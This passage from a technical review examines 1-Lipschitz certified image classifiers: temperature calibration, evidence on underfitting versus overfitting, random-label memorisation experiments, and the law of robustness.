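Chiron and colleagues report one run on each of the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, LiST settled at L ≈ 25, with 57.3% clean accuracy, 10.4% certified accuracy and an ECE of 1.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it settled at L ≈ 14.7, with 42.8% clean accuracy, 12.9% certified accuracy and an ECE of 2.1%. Lai and colleagues' LipConvNet with logit annealing had lower clean accuracy (48.6% on CIFAR-100 and 39.4% on Tiny-ImageNet) but far higher certified accuracy (35.4% and 28.1%). The architectures differ, but anyone who mainly wants certificates would prefer the LipConvNet.

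The calibrated L also depends on the amount of data. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 34.7 with 50,000 images to 15.7 with 10,000 and 5.2 with 1,000. A network trained on fewer images has a larger generalisation gap, so it becomes overconfident at a lower L. This is a more likely reason for the fall than the one Chiron and colleagues give, a less complex task, because the task was still to recognise the same ten classes.

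### One criterion among several

Calibration determines L without a search over many training runs, but only for a given offset. LiST fits the temperature to the logits without the offset, so the larger margins that an offset requires probably make the network look overconfident, and LiST then lowers L. Chiron and colleagues varied the offset and obtained a curve of calibrated networks, from accurate to robust. They acknowledge that the user still has to choose a point on this curve, and present LiST as reducing the settings to tune from two to one.

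Even without an offset, calibration does not identify a single point on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Neither the 1-Lipschitz network with its logits multiplied by 1.85 nor the network that LiST finds needs further temperature correction. The first has a clean accuracy of 63.1% and a certified accuracy of 55.9%, while the second has a clean accuracy over 23 points higher but a much lower certified accuracy. A network that always gives ten equally common classes a probability of 10% each is also perfectly calibrated, though it is no more accurate than chance.

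In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) give a reason to choose L differently if the goal is good probabilities. They split the expected loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the outputs would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. Temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged. They show that the two errors reach their minima at different regularisation strengths in a model of regularised logistic regression. They therefore recommend minimising refinement error during training and correcting calibration afterwards.

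In their image experiments, they used ordinary networks and chose when to stop training, not L. A Lipschitz bound is a form of regularisation, so L could be chosen the same way, by training at several values of L, applying temperature scaling to each network and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. This might select a different L than LiST does, and it would require more training runs.

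Someone who needs certificates at a particular radius can choose the Lipschitz constant for that radius instead of for calibration, as Brau and colleagues do with the offset. At a radius of 36/255, the network trained at L = 4 had about twice the certified accuracy of the one trained at L = 32, and temperature scaling could correct the L = 4 network's confidence without affecting its certificates.

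Calibration on clean images is also weak evidence about confidence under attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows that attacks can severely damage calibration, and *CalCErt* (2026) notes that robust accuracy does not imply robust calibration.

A small Lipschitz constant limits how much a perturbation can change a network's confidence. The gradient of a softmax probability with respect to the logits has norm at most √2/4, so a perturbation of length r can change the confidence of a network with Lipschitz constant L by at most (√2/4)·L·r. At r = 36/255, this is about 9 percentage points for the rescaled 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant is 1.85. For the LiST network, with L ≈ 34.7, the bound exceeds 100 points and so doesn't restrict the change.

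## Signs of underfitting in certified image classifiers

The view that 1-Lipschitz networks lack capacity rests largely on benchmark results. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, while ordinary networks easily exceed 95% clean accuracy. If differently labelled images lie at least 2ε apart, some classifier can label them all correctly with a radius of ε. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that standard datasets meet this condition, so accuracy and robustness need not conflict. We cannot tell from test results alone why trained networks fall so far short.

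### Test figures without training figures

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* by Hu and colleagues and the BRONet paper by Lai and colleagues both include comparisons with earlier networks. The table gives the best results at 36/255 from those comparisons. CHORD LiResNet is the network from the first paper. All figures are percentages on held-out images, and the third column shows whether the training set included images from a generative model.

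| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet-L | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | BRONet | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet-L | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | CHORD LiResNet | Yes | 62.1 | 50.1 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | CHORD LiResNet | Yes | 48.4 | 37.0 | 26.8 | 18.6 |
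| ImageNet | BRONet | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| | BRONet | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

*LipNeXt* (Hu et al., January 2026) has since surpassed these results, reporting the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is up to 8 points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

The ranking also depends on the radius. Without generated images, Prach and Lampert's largest AOL network certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, 6.5 points more than BRONet-L, although its clean accuracy is 10 points lower.

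The result tables in these two papers and in the layer comparison by Prach and colleagues contain no training loss, and no clean or certified accuracy on the training set, for any of the four datasets. Lai and colleagues plot the training margins for three losses but do not tabulate how many training images each network labels or certifies correctly.

Without training-set figures, a test accuracy of 81.6% does not show whether a network underfits or overfits. The network could label 82% of its training images correctly, which would indicate underfitting, or all of them, which would indicate overfitting. Clean training accuracy is not enough to diagnose certified accuracy either, because certified accuracy generalises worse than clean accuracy, as Leino notes.

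### Extra layers and generated images

Hu and colleagues make the most direct statement about training data in these papers. They started from LiResNet, a residual network whose designers found little benefit from going beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels. They say a network of that size cannot even overfit the CIFAR-10 training set, but they do not give its training accuracy or say whether it fails on the labels, the margins or only the loss.

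Mangal and colleagues explain why adding depth is harder in certified networks than in ordinary ones. A residual block computes x + g(x), and the simple bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. If g has a constant of 1, each block has a bound of 2 and twelve blocks have a bound of 4,096, even if the true constant is much smaller. LiResNet avoids this by making g linear, so the block is a single matrix I + W whose norm is easy to compute. However, a linear g is less expressive than a nonlinear one.

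Hu and colleagues therefore added capacity elsewhere. They put eight dense layers, which connect every input to every output, just before the classification head. Each has 2,048 units, so together they contain about 34 million weights. In the final version these are Cholesky-orthogonalised residual dense (CHORD) layers. Each one starts from a trainable square matrix V and forms A = I + V. The Cholesky decomposition then gives a lower triangular matrix C with C·Cᵀ = A·Aᵀ, and the layer multiplies its input by W = C⁻¹·A. This matrix is orthogonal because

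W·Wᵀ = C⁻¹·A·Aᵀ·(C⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

When V is small, W is close to the identity, so the layer passes its input through almost unchanged. This helps when training a stack of such layers.

The next table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after each successive change by Hu and colleagues. The neck is the part of the network that turns convolutional features into a single vector.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
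|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, with an earlier set of generated images | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Eight dense layers added | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Cholesky orthogonalisation in the neck | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| CHORD layers in place of the dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Better generated images, and more of them | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Final network, real images only | 69.2 | 39.0 |

The total gain is 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100, though the abstract reports up to 8.5. Changes to the network contribute 5.6 and 5.0 of these points, respectively. The first change, the only one that adds many weights, contributes 3.4 and 2.1 points. The two orthogonalisation steps contribute 2.2 and 2.9 by constraining the layers differently. The new generated images contribute the remaining 2.5 and 3.6.

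Adding more weights did not always help. Using sixteen dense layers instead of eight raised certified accuracy by only another 0.3 or 0.4 points. Adding spatial-MLP blocks, which mix information across the whole image, changed it by between −0.3 and +0.3 points.

This breakdown understates the role of data, since the baseline already used generated images. When Hu and colleagues trained the final network on real images alone, its certified accuracy fell by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100, below that of the original, smaller LiResNet trained with generated images. They did not test the smaller network on real images alone, so we don't know how much the dense layers help without the extra data.

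On ImageNet, the original LiResNet reached 35.0% certified accuracy without generated images, and the CHORD version reached 38.3% with two million of them. Lai and colleagues retrained the CHORD version on real images only and obtained 35.3%. Their training settings differ from the original ones, but the comparison suggests that most of the gain came from the generated images.

We would not expect a network that had run out of capacity on 50,000 images to improve by 9 points when trained on many more. Hu and colleagues explain that generated images are easier to classify on average, and they observed that training accuracy rises faster on them. In their account, the network uses much of its capacity to memorize hard images, such as outliers and those near the decision boundary, and adding easy images lowers the proportion of hard ones, which leaves more capacity for a robust boundary.

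The test results are equally consistent with the usual explanation that more data reduces overfitting. For the network trained only on real images, accuracy on those training images should be low if the network lacks capacity and high if it overfits. Hu and colleagues do not report this accuracy.

### Larger networks and longer training

Prach and colleagues varied size and training time separately. They built the same convolutional architecture from seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer, in four sizes from about 1.6 million to 100 million parameters, and trained each network for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one GPU. One layer, LOT, needed too much memory at the largest size. The table gives the certified accuracy of the other six layers on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.

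| Layer | Smallest, 2 hours | Largest, 2 hours | Smallest, 24 hours | Largest, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 55.6 | 51.4 | 59.1 | 61.5 |
| BCOP | 55.0 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| Cayley | 57.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| CPL | 58.2 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| SLL | 56.4 | 38.9 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| SOC | 55.1 | 46.2 | 61.3 | 65.4 |

After two hours of training, the largest network was worse than the smallest for five of the six layers, but after 24 hours it was better for all six. This is because large networks complete far fewer epochs in the same time. In two hours, the smallest Cayley network completed 356 epochs and the largest completed 17.

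After 24 hours of training, having 64 times as many parameters raised certified accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.1 points. For three of the layers, a network a quarter of the largest size did better than the largest one. The large networks had probably not finished improving, so these results may understate the effect of capacity. Extending training from 10 to 24 hours raised their certified accuracy by 0.7 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.1 to 1.3 for the smallest networks. Prach and colleagues had also chosen the learning rates in two-hour runs and kept them for the longer ones.

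The number of parameters is a poor measure of useful capacity. Prach and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which process one position at a time. The largest CPL network with 1×1 convolutions had about 45 million parameters, but its certified accuracy was 61.1%, below the 62.5% of the smallest network with 3×3 convolutions.

Lai and colleagues varied width and rank in BRONet. Its layers multiply their input by

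W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has m rows and n columns. This matrix reverses n directions of the m-dimensional input and leaves the others alone, so a larger n, the rank, gives the layer more freedom up to a point. On CIFAR-100 they compared ranks from m/8 to 3m/4. Certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 39.0% and 39.5% in a network with 256 channels, with no clear trend. Doubling the channels to 512 raised it by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the rank.

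Their larger LipConvNets show similar gains. Doubling the initial width from 32 to 64 channels increased certified accuracy from 35.4% to 36.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.1% to 28.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Lai and colleagues chose the lowest rank for BRONet on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, "to mitigate overfitting". The same paper attributes the small margins of Lipschitz networks to limited capacity. Both can be true if the network fits the labels too closely and still fails to reach large margins, but the concern about overfitting makes it hard to defend a general claim that these networks underfit.

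The largest networks are the billion-parameter models in *LipNeXt*. Hu and colleagues removed two obstacles to training networks this large. Their optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal as it updates them, so the network does not have to convert unconstrained matrices into orthogonal ones at every step. They also replaced convolutions, which take a lot of computation to orthogonalise, with shifts of the features across the image. Training also stays stable in low-precision arithmetic.

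The gain of up to 8 points on ImageNet shows that earlier networks had not reached the limit set by a Lipschitz bound. It does not measure the effect of size alone, since the architecture and optimiser changed too.

### The capacity needed to certify a corner

Leino gives a reason why certification itself might use up capacity. MaxMin networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and their scores are linear within each one. The set of points at a fixed distance from a decision boundary curves around every corner of the boundary, so it is usually not piecewise linear.

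The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network can be smaller than the true distance to its decision boundary. For example, a network with two inputs a and b and the 1-Lipschitz score max(a, b) predicts one class if both inputs are negative and the other class elsewhere, so its boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. When a and b are both positive, the nearest point of the boundary is this corner, at a distance of √(a² + b²), but the certified radius is only max(a, b). At (0.4, 0.4), the true distance is 0.57 and the certified radius is 0.4. The network cannot certify this point at a radius of 0.5, although no perturbation of that length changes the prediction.

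Leino proves that no piecewise-linear network with this boundary can certify exactly the robust points, although a general Lipschitz function can do so by using the distance to the boundary as its score.

The problem can be much worse in many dimensions. Where d perpendicular faces meet, Leino considers the cube of uncertified points opposite the corner, with sides of length ε. Only the points in the cube within ε of the corner are truly vulnerable. Their share of the volume is

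π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2^d),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The share is 79% for d = 2 but only 0.25% for d = 10, so nearly all the uncertified points near such a corner are in fact robust.

Leino tested how much capacity a network needs in practice to fit a corner in the decision boundary. The data were two classes of points in the plane around a right-angled corner, all at least ε from the boundary. A network with one hidden layer of two MaxMin units can represent this boundary exactly. Leino trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden units for 64 epochs each, using a GloRo loss and a final target radius of 0.5. The 20-unit network certified more points than the exact two-unit solution, but only the 200-unit network came close to certifying all of them.

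The two smaller networks blunted the sharp corner instead of keeping it and leaving robust points uncertified. Leino infers that too little capacity for certification may show up partly as underfitting, which would help explain the low clean accuracy of certified networks.

The factor of 100 is probably too high for this corner. Consider the maximum of seven linear functions with slope 1 whose directions are 15° apart, from the a-axis to the b-axis. This maximum is a 1-Lipschitz score with exactly the right boundary, and around the corner it is within 1% of the true distance. A deeper network could compute it with few units. In a network with one hidden layer, each pair of MaxMin units creates a crease across the whole plane, so bending the scores near the corner also bends them elsewhere. Training difficulty may also have increased the number of units needed.

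The requirement could be far greater in higher dimensions, because the number of directions needed to cover a rounded corner grows exponentially with the dimension d. Nobody knows how many such corners lie near real images, and Leino warns against extrapolating from the toy example.

Attacks give a partial test of whether a benchmark network fails to certify many robust images. If it does, far more images will withstand attacks than the network certifies. Hu and colleagues tested their CHORD network on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, the network classified 82.3% of images correctly under attack and certified 78.1%. Perfect certificates for the same predictions could therefore add at most 4.2 points to certified accuracy, whereas the network misclassifies 13% of images with no perturbation. At 108/255 the gap is much larger, with 69.6% correct under attack and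 53.5% certified.

Corners are only one possible source of these gaps. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate also underestimates the distance wherever the score rises less steeply than its bound allows. The check is even less informative about blunted corners, because they lower clean accuracy as any other kind of underfitting would. Comparing smooth and piecewise-linear activations in otherwise identical networks would better test Leino's explanation.

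Leino also expects extra capacity to widen the generalisation gap in certified accuracy, even if the boundary itself generalises well. This is because training rewards a network for rounding corners near training images, but test images may lie near other corners.

### A complexity bound on the training loss

Lai and colleagues argue from statistics that Lipschitz networks cannot make the training loss small. They use the ramp loss, which is 1 if the margin M is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least τ, and 1 − M/τ in between. Let R̂ be the average ramp loss on n training images and Pₑ the probability of misclassifying a new image. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability 1 − δ,

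R̂ ≥ Pₑ − 2ℜ − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of the available networks can follow random plus and minus signs assigned to the training images. Lai and colleagues bound ℜ by L/τ times the average length of the images. A small Lipschitz constant L therefore limits ℜ, and they conclude that a small L raises the lowest possible training loss.

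The proof rearranges a standard generalisation bound. The ramp loss is 1 on every misclassified image, so Pₑ is at most the expected ramp loss on new images. That expected loss is at most R̂ + 2ℜ plus the square-root term. Moving the last two terms to the other side gives the theorem.

The theorem shows that networks of low complexity perform similarly on training and test images, but not that they perform badly on either. If Pₑ were zero, the right-hand side would be negative and the training loss could also be zero. The theorem takes the test error as given, so it cannot explain why that error is high.

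The CIFAR-10 numbers are also uninformative. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.016. BRONet-L misclassifies 18.4% of test images, so the theorem implies a training loss above zero only if ℜ is below 0.084. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of nearly 30 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. With L = 1 and τ = 0.2, roughly the margin for a certificate at 36/255, the bound on ℜ is about 150. By definition, ℜ cannot exceed 0.5 for a loss between 0 and 1, so this bound excludes no possible value of ℜ.

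The networks that Prach and Lampert trained to fit CIFAR-10 with a required margin suggest that the true complexity is large. They have a ramp loss near zero at that margin and a high test error. By the theorem, this is possible only if ℜ is large.

### Other causes that look like a lack of capacity

Weak optimisation can make one design look less capable than another. Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of dense layer in the same network on the same data. Ordinary dense layers, constrained only by the GloRo loss, reached a certified accuracy of 77.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.1% for CHORD layers. An ordinary layer can represent every orthogonal matrix, so lower capacity cannot explain its lower score. It also performed poorly early in training and overtook two of the other designs only after about 300 to 600 epochs.

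BRONet's layers can represent only symmetric orthogonal matrices, a small part of what some other orthogonal layers can represent. Lai and colleagues compared seven convolutional layers, with generated images in the training set, and BRONet's still had the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on both CIFAR datasets. The lead over the next best layer was only 0.1 or 0.2 points, but the restriction evidently did little harm.

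The loss can have a larger effect than any of these changes in architecture. In Prach and Lampert's sweep, changing the settings of one loss moved the same AOL network's clean accuracy from 79.8% to 48.2%. CHORD LiResNet and BRONet both train on CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 108/255, three times the radius usually used to compare results. Training for these wider margins may cause part of their clean error.

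Augmentation complicates even a direct measurement of training accuracy. Each batch for CHORD LiResNet contains 256 real images and 768 generated ones. Low accuracy on such batches would not show that the network cannot fit the 50,000 original images, because it is trained to fit the generated images as well.

Benchmarks can show that a certain accuracy is achievable under a Lipschitz bound, and each new record disproves an earlier guess about the limit. They can also show that a larger network does better under a particular training recipe, but the improvement may come from greater capacity, easier optimisation or better generalisation. To measure capacity itself, one would have to train without augmentation, using a loss that prioritises fitting, until progress stops, and then count the original training images that the network labels correctly and certifies.

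## Experiments that make the networks memorise their training data

Two published experiments come close to that test. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on random labels. Prach and Lampert trained two networks on the true labels of CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted those labels with wide margins.

### Random labels

Giving every training image a random label removes any connection between the images and their classes, so a network can reach high training accuracy only by memorising individual images. The test measures whether a network can fit its training data, separately from whether it learns anything useful.

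Béthune and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units with MaxMin activations, and about 4.3 million parameters. They trained it for 250 epochs without augmentation, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the results on the training set, in per cent.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
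|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, s = 256 | 99.9 | 38.2 | 2.1 |
| HKR, m = 36/255, α = 256 | 99.8 | 91 | 19 |

On test images, both networks had a clean accuracy of 1%, which is chance for 100 classes, and a certified accuracy of zero.

The two networks have the same architecture and fit the labels equally well, so the difference in certified accuracy comes from the loss. At s = 256, a margin of 0.05 over each of the other 99 classes already brings the cross-entropy down to about 0.0003, whereas a certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. This fits Brau and colleagues' general point that knowing a network's Lipschitz constant does not produce large certificates unless training also pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

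The exact radii are a little uncertain. The hinge term in this HKR loss falls to zero at a margin of 36/255, which guarantees a radius of only about 25/255. If the published figures use a valid multi-class certificate, the term that rewards a high average margin must have raised the margins of most images enough to reach the published radii. The clean accuracies do not depend on this, and they alone show that a fairly small 1-Lipschitz network can learn an arbitrary labelling of 50,000 images.

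### How random labels can be certified

A network can certify 91% of its answers even when those answers are noise, because a certificate only guarantees that the prediction stays the same for nearby inputs. Béthune and colleagues explain the result with a nearest-neighbour argument, in which the certified radius around a training image can grow to half the distance to the closest image with a different label.

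A 1-Lipschitz function can fit distinct training images whatever their labels. Let δ be the distance between the closest two training images with different labels. Give each training image a logit of t for its own label and 0 for every other. Images with the same label then have identical logits, and images with different labels have logit vectors √2·t apart. If t = δ/√2, every pair of training images satisfies the 1-Lipschitz bound. By Kirszbraun's theorem, some 1-Lipschitz function on the whole image space then takes these values on the training images. Every training image has margin t, so its certified radius is t/√2 = δ/2.

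*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) builds a similar classifier from an image's distance to each class. It also measures the distance between real images, taken as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The smallest such distance between CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212. The Euclidean distance is at least as large, so with the true labels the construction certifies every training image at a radius of at least 0.106, or 27/255. Random labelling can give different labels to two nearly identical pictures of the same object, so δ may be smaller with random labels.

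Most images are much farther from their nearest neighbour than the closest pair are from each other. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 would need about 10³¹ images before a typical test image had a neighbour at a distance of about 1. With the growth rate they fitted, this implies that the nearest of 50,000 training images is typically around 9 away. Half of that is about 30 times the usual benchmark radius of 36/255, so certifying noise at that radius uses only a small fraction of the available distance.

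Another experiment left little room between images by projecting CIFAR-10 onto the 1,024 directions in which the images vary least, which hold only 0.02% of the total variance. Two images are typically about 20 apart in the full space but only about 0.3 apart after the projection, and half of that distance is roughly 36/255. An ordinary network still labelled 99% of the projected training images correctly, but the 1-Lipschitz network could not certify any of them.

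### True labels with a wide margin

In their memorisation experiment, Prach and Lampert used the true labels but required much larger margins. They set the offset in the loss to √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1, about seven times the usual benchmark radius. They trained a convolutional network with CPL layers and an eight-layer fully connected network with AOL layers and roughly 70 million parameters. They used no augmentation and trained for 3,000 epochs, or nearly 600,000 steps.

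Both networks fitted the training set robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified training accuracy even at a radius of 1. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert note that fitting the data this robustly seems to require very many epochs.

True labels are easier to fit than random ones, because features shared by many pictures of ships help the network fit all of them. But a radius of 1 is much harder to certify than 36/255. The two experiments therefore test different limits, and neither combined random labels with a radius of 1.

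Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not what currently limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows this for fitting the training set, since their networks already fit it almost perfectly and a larger network could hardly do better. It does not show that their networks could represent a classifier that is robust on all images of the same kind. Such a classifier must also keep its decision boundary away from images it has never seen, which could require a more complicated function than memorising 50,000 examples does.

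They make this qualification themselves and expect larger models to help once the training set is a few orders of magnitude bigger. A larger network might also generalise better from the same data, which could explain the small gains Prach and colleagues saw from larger networks in their layer comparison.

### The same layers without a demand for robustness

Another possible explanation for the poor test results is that 1-Lipschitz architectures generalise badly whatever they are trained to do. For example, they usually lack the max pooling and batch normalisation that ordinary image classifiers rely on. Prach and Lampert tested this by building one 1-Lipschitz architecture and changing only the loss.

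Their loss divides the logits z by their standard deviation plus a constant t, subtracts 1 from the true class's result and then applies cross-entropy:

cross-entropy(z / (std(z) + t) − y, y),

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. At t = 0, multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. The network can then reach a low loss with logits that hardly differ, so the Lipschitz bound no longer limits the fit. At t = 1/10, the loss can magnify the logits by at most a factor of 10, and the network needs real differences between them.

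| t | Clean test accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 0.0 |
| 1/10 | 76.8 | 61.7 |

An ordinary convolutional network in the same paper reached 94%. The 1-Lipschitz network in the first row nearly matches it, whereas a gap to unconstrained networks remained in Chiron and colleagues' experiments. This result also shows that training can find an accurate 1-Lipschitz network, which the rescaling argument could not show.

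Prach and Lampert started from random orthogonal weights because the near-identity initialisation that suits robust training gave lower clean accuracy. They also found it hard to do without batch normalisation, so they replaced it with the division by the standard deviation. No value of t gave both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy.

### Why other experiments report underfitting

Hu and colleagues state that a LiResNet of the original size cannot overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. That statement and these results can both be correct, despite seeming to contradict each other, because the experiments differ in loss, augmentation, training length and amount of data.

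Two experiments in Béthune and colleagues' paper show the effect of the loss. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, training accuracy was low at s = 0.25. The random-label experiment had the same number of training images, the same pixel range, no augmentation and slightly fewer epochs, but it reached 99.9% with a scale s about 1,000 times larger. Its learning rate was also 100 times higher and its architecture was different, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to s. But random labels on 100 classes are much harder to fit than true labels on ten, so if the networks were generally unable to fit data, they would have failed on the random labels first.

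Prach and Lampert measured the effect of augmentation on a simplified version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the 16 directions in which the images vary most. A 1-Lipschitz convolutional network certified 64% of the training images at 36/255 with random crops, flips and erased patches, and 97% without augmentation. A low training score under augmentation is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks capacity.

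On complete CIFAR-10 images, with augmentation and a moderate offset of 1/4, the same kind of network certified 93% of the training set and 62% of the test set. The benchmark papers leave out this comparison. The network fell 7 points short of certifying the whole training set, but its generalisation gap was 31 points. Overfitting was therefore a far larger problem than underfitting for this network, even in a fairly standard training run.

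Wide margins appear late in training. The large networks in the layer comparison were trained for two hours, so their low certified accuracy is weak evidence of what they could fit in 3,000 epochs.

The amount of data differs too, since Hu and colleagues' best recipe relies heavily on generated images. A network that can memorise 50,000 images may well be unable to fit a million, and Prach and Lampert's gains from generated data eventually faded when they did not enlarge the network. Hu and colleagues' claim may therefore be true of LiResNet as they trained it, but the memorisation experiments contradict it as a claim about 1-Lipschitz networks in general.

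### The law of robustness

There is a theorem that might appear to rule out these results. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model can fit noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant only if it has many parameters. For n training examples with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant L must be at least of order

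√(n·d/p),

up to logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, L has to be around √d. Keeping L constant takes about n·d parameters.

The proof is mainly a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, such a function is close to its average value almost everywhere. This property, called isoperimetry, holds for points spread evenly over a sphere, among other cases. The function can therefore be near +1 or near −1 on a large share of the inputs, but not both, and the rarer case has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n random labels is then at most about exp(−n·d/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about n·d/L²,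 which rearranges to the law.

The full theorem also covers models that fit the training data imperfectly. If σ² is the part of the squared error due to label noise, any model whose training error is ε below σ² must have L of order (ε/σ)·√(n·d/p) or more.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is close to the best possible for well-separated points. Using another version of the nearest-neighbour idea, they place a smooth bump around each training point. The label sets the bump's height, and the bumps are narrow enough not to overlap. Each bump needs d numbers for its position and one for its height, so n·(d + 1) parameters are enough.

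The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large, and Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that networks with a single hidden layer and ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations cannot violate the law in this way, which had been an open question. With m hidden units, L must be at least of order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor, whatever the size of the weights, so fitting noise robustly takes about one hidden unit per example.

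Shmalo's proof relies on the creases that ReLU units create in a function. Creases along different hyperplanes cannot cancel out, so if the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can change by at most 2L at any crease. This limits how many different functions the network can represent, even when its weights are very large. The result changes little for 1-Lipschitz networks, because their layers already keep the weights small and the original theorem covers these networks.

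### Does the law conflict with the experiments?

Comparing the law with the experiments requires converting units. The theorem assumes inputs at a distance of about 1 from their average and outputs of ±1. A 1-Lipschitz classifier that certifies its training images at radius r corresponds to a function that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of r, with slope 1/r. CIFAR images lie about 14 from the average image if each of the 3,072 pixel values has a standard deviation of 0.25. In the theorem's units, L is therefore about 14/r.

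| Experiment | Radius r | Parameters p | Lower limit √(n·d/p) | L in the same units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 4.3 million | 6 | About 100 |
| True labels, CIFAR-10 | 1 | About 70 million | 1.5 | About 14 |

Both networks are well above the limit, so neither conflicts with the theorem. The figures are rough because they leave out the theorem's constants and logarithms, and real images do not satisfy its assumptions exactly. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, which would lower the limit further. The second row is also a weak test, because the true labels of CIFAR-10 contain little noise and the theorem places almost no constraint on fitting labels without noise.

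The same calculation shows why the benchmark radius requires few parameters. Fitting 50,000 noisy CIFAR images with L = 1 in the theorem's units would require about 150 million parameters. For a radius of 36/255, L can be about 100, which reduces the requirement by a factor of 10,000 to about 15,000 parameters. Other constraints on memorisation then matter more than the law does.

Even the larger figure may be too high for some data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that a number of parameters proportional to n, without the factor d, may be enough. Its lower limit, which applies to any bounded data distribution, grows only as n^(1/d). For 50,000 images, n^(1/d) is about 1.5 if d is 28, Prach and Lampert's estimate of CIFAR-10's effective dimension, and practically 1 if d is 3,072.

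*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many parameters ReLU networks with no Lipschitz constraint need to memorise n examples robustly. The answer depends on ρ, the required radius divided by the largest possible one, which is half the distance between the closest differently labelled points. The paper proves that when ρ is very small, robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation, about √n up to logarithmic factors, and that the number rises with ρ. It also constructs datasets, with more examples than input dimensions d, for which the first hidden layer needs at least ρ²·d units. With 3,072 inputs and 1,024 units, as in the random-label network, a ReLU network could not memorise such a dataset at a ρ above 0.58.

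More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Order Matter* that fitting noise with a small Lipschitz constant L forces a gap between robust training loss and robust test loss. No model can have an expected squared error below the noise variance σ² on new data. On the training set, a perturbation of length r changes the output by at most L·r, so a model that fits the noise exactly has a robust squared error of at most (L·r)². The gap is therefore at least σ² − (L·r)². For random labels of ±1, σ² is 1, and at half the certified radius L·r is 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.75. The random-label networks show the same pattern in accuracy, with up to 91% of training images certified but no test images.

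Bubeck and Sellke used their law to estimate that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robust network had at the time, in a discussion they call highly speculative. The estimate assumes 14 million images, about ten times as many as in the standard ImageNet benchmark, and a roughly constant L in the theorem's units. Certified classifiers aim for much smaller radii, for which the law requires far fewer parameters, so the estimate is not good evidence that today's 1-Lipschitz networks are too small.

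## What learning theory guarantees about generalisation

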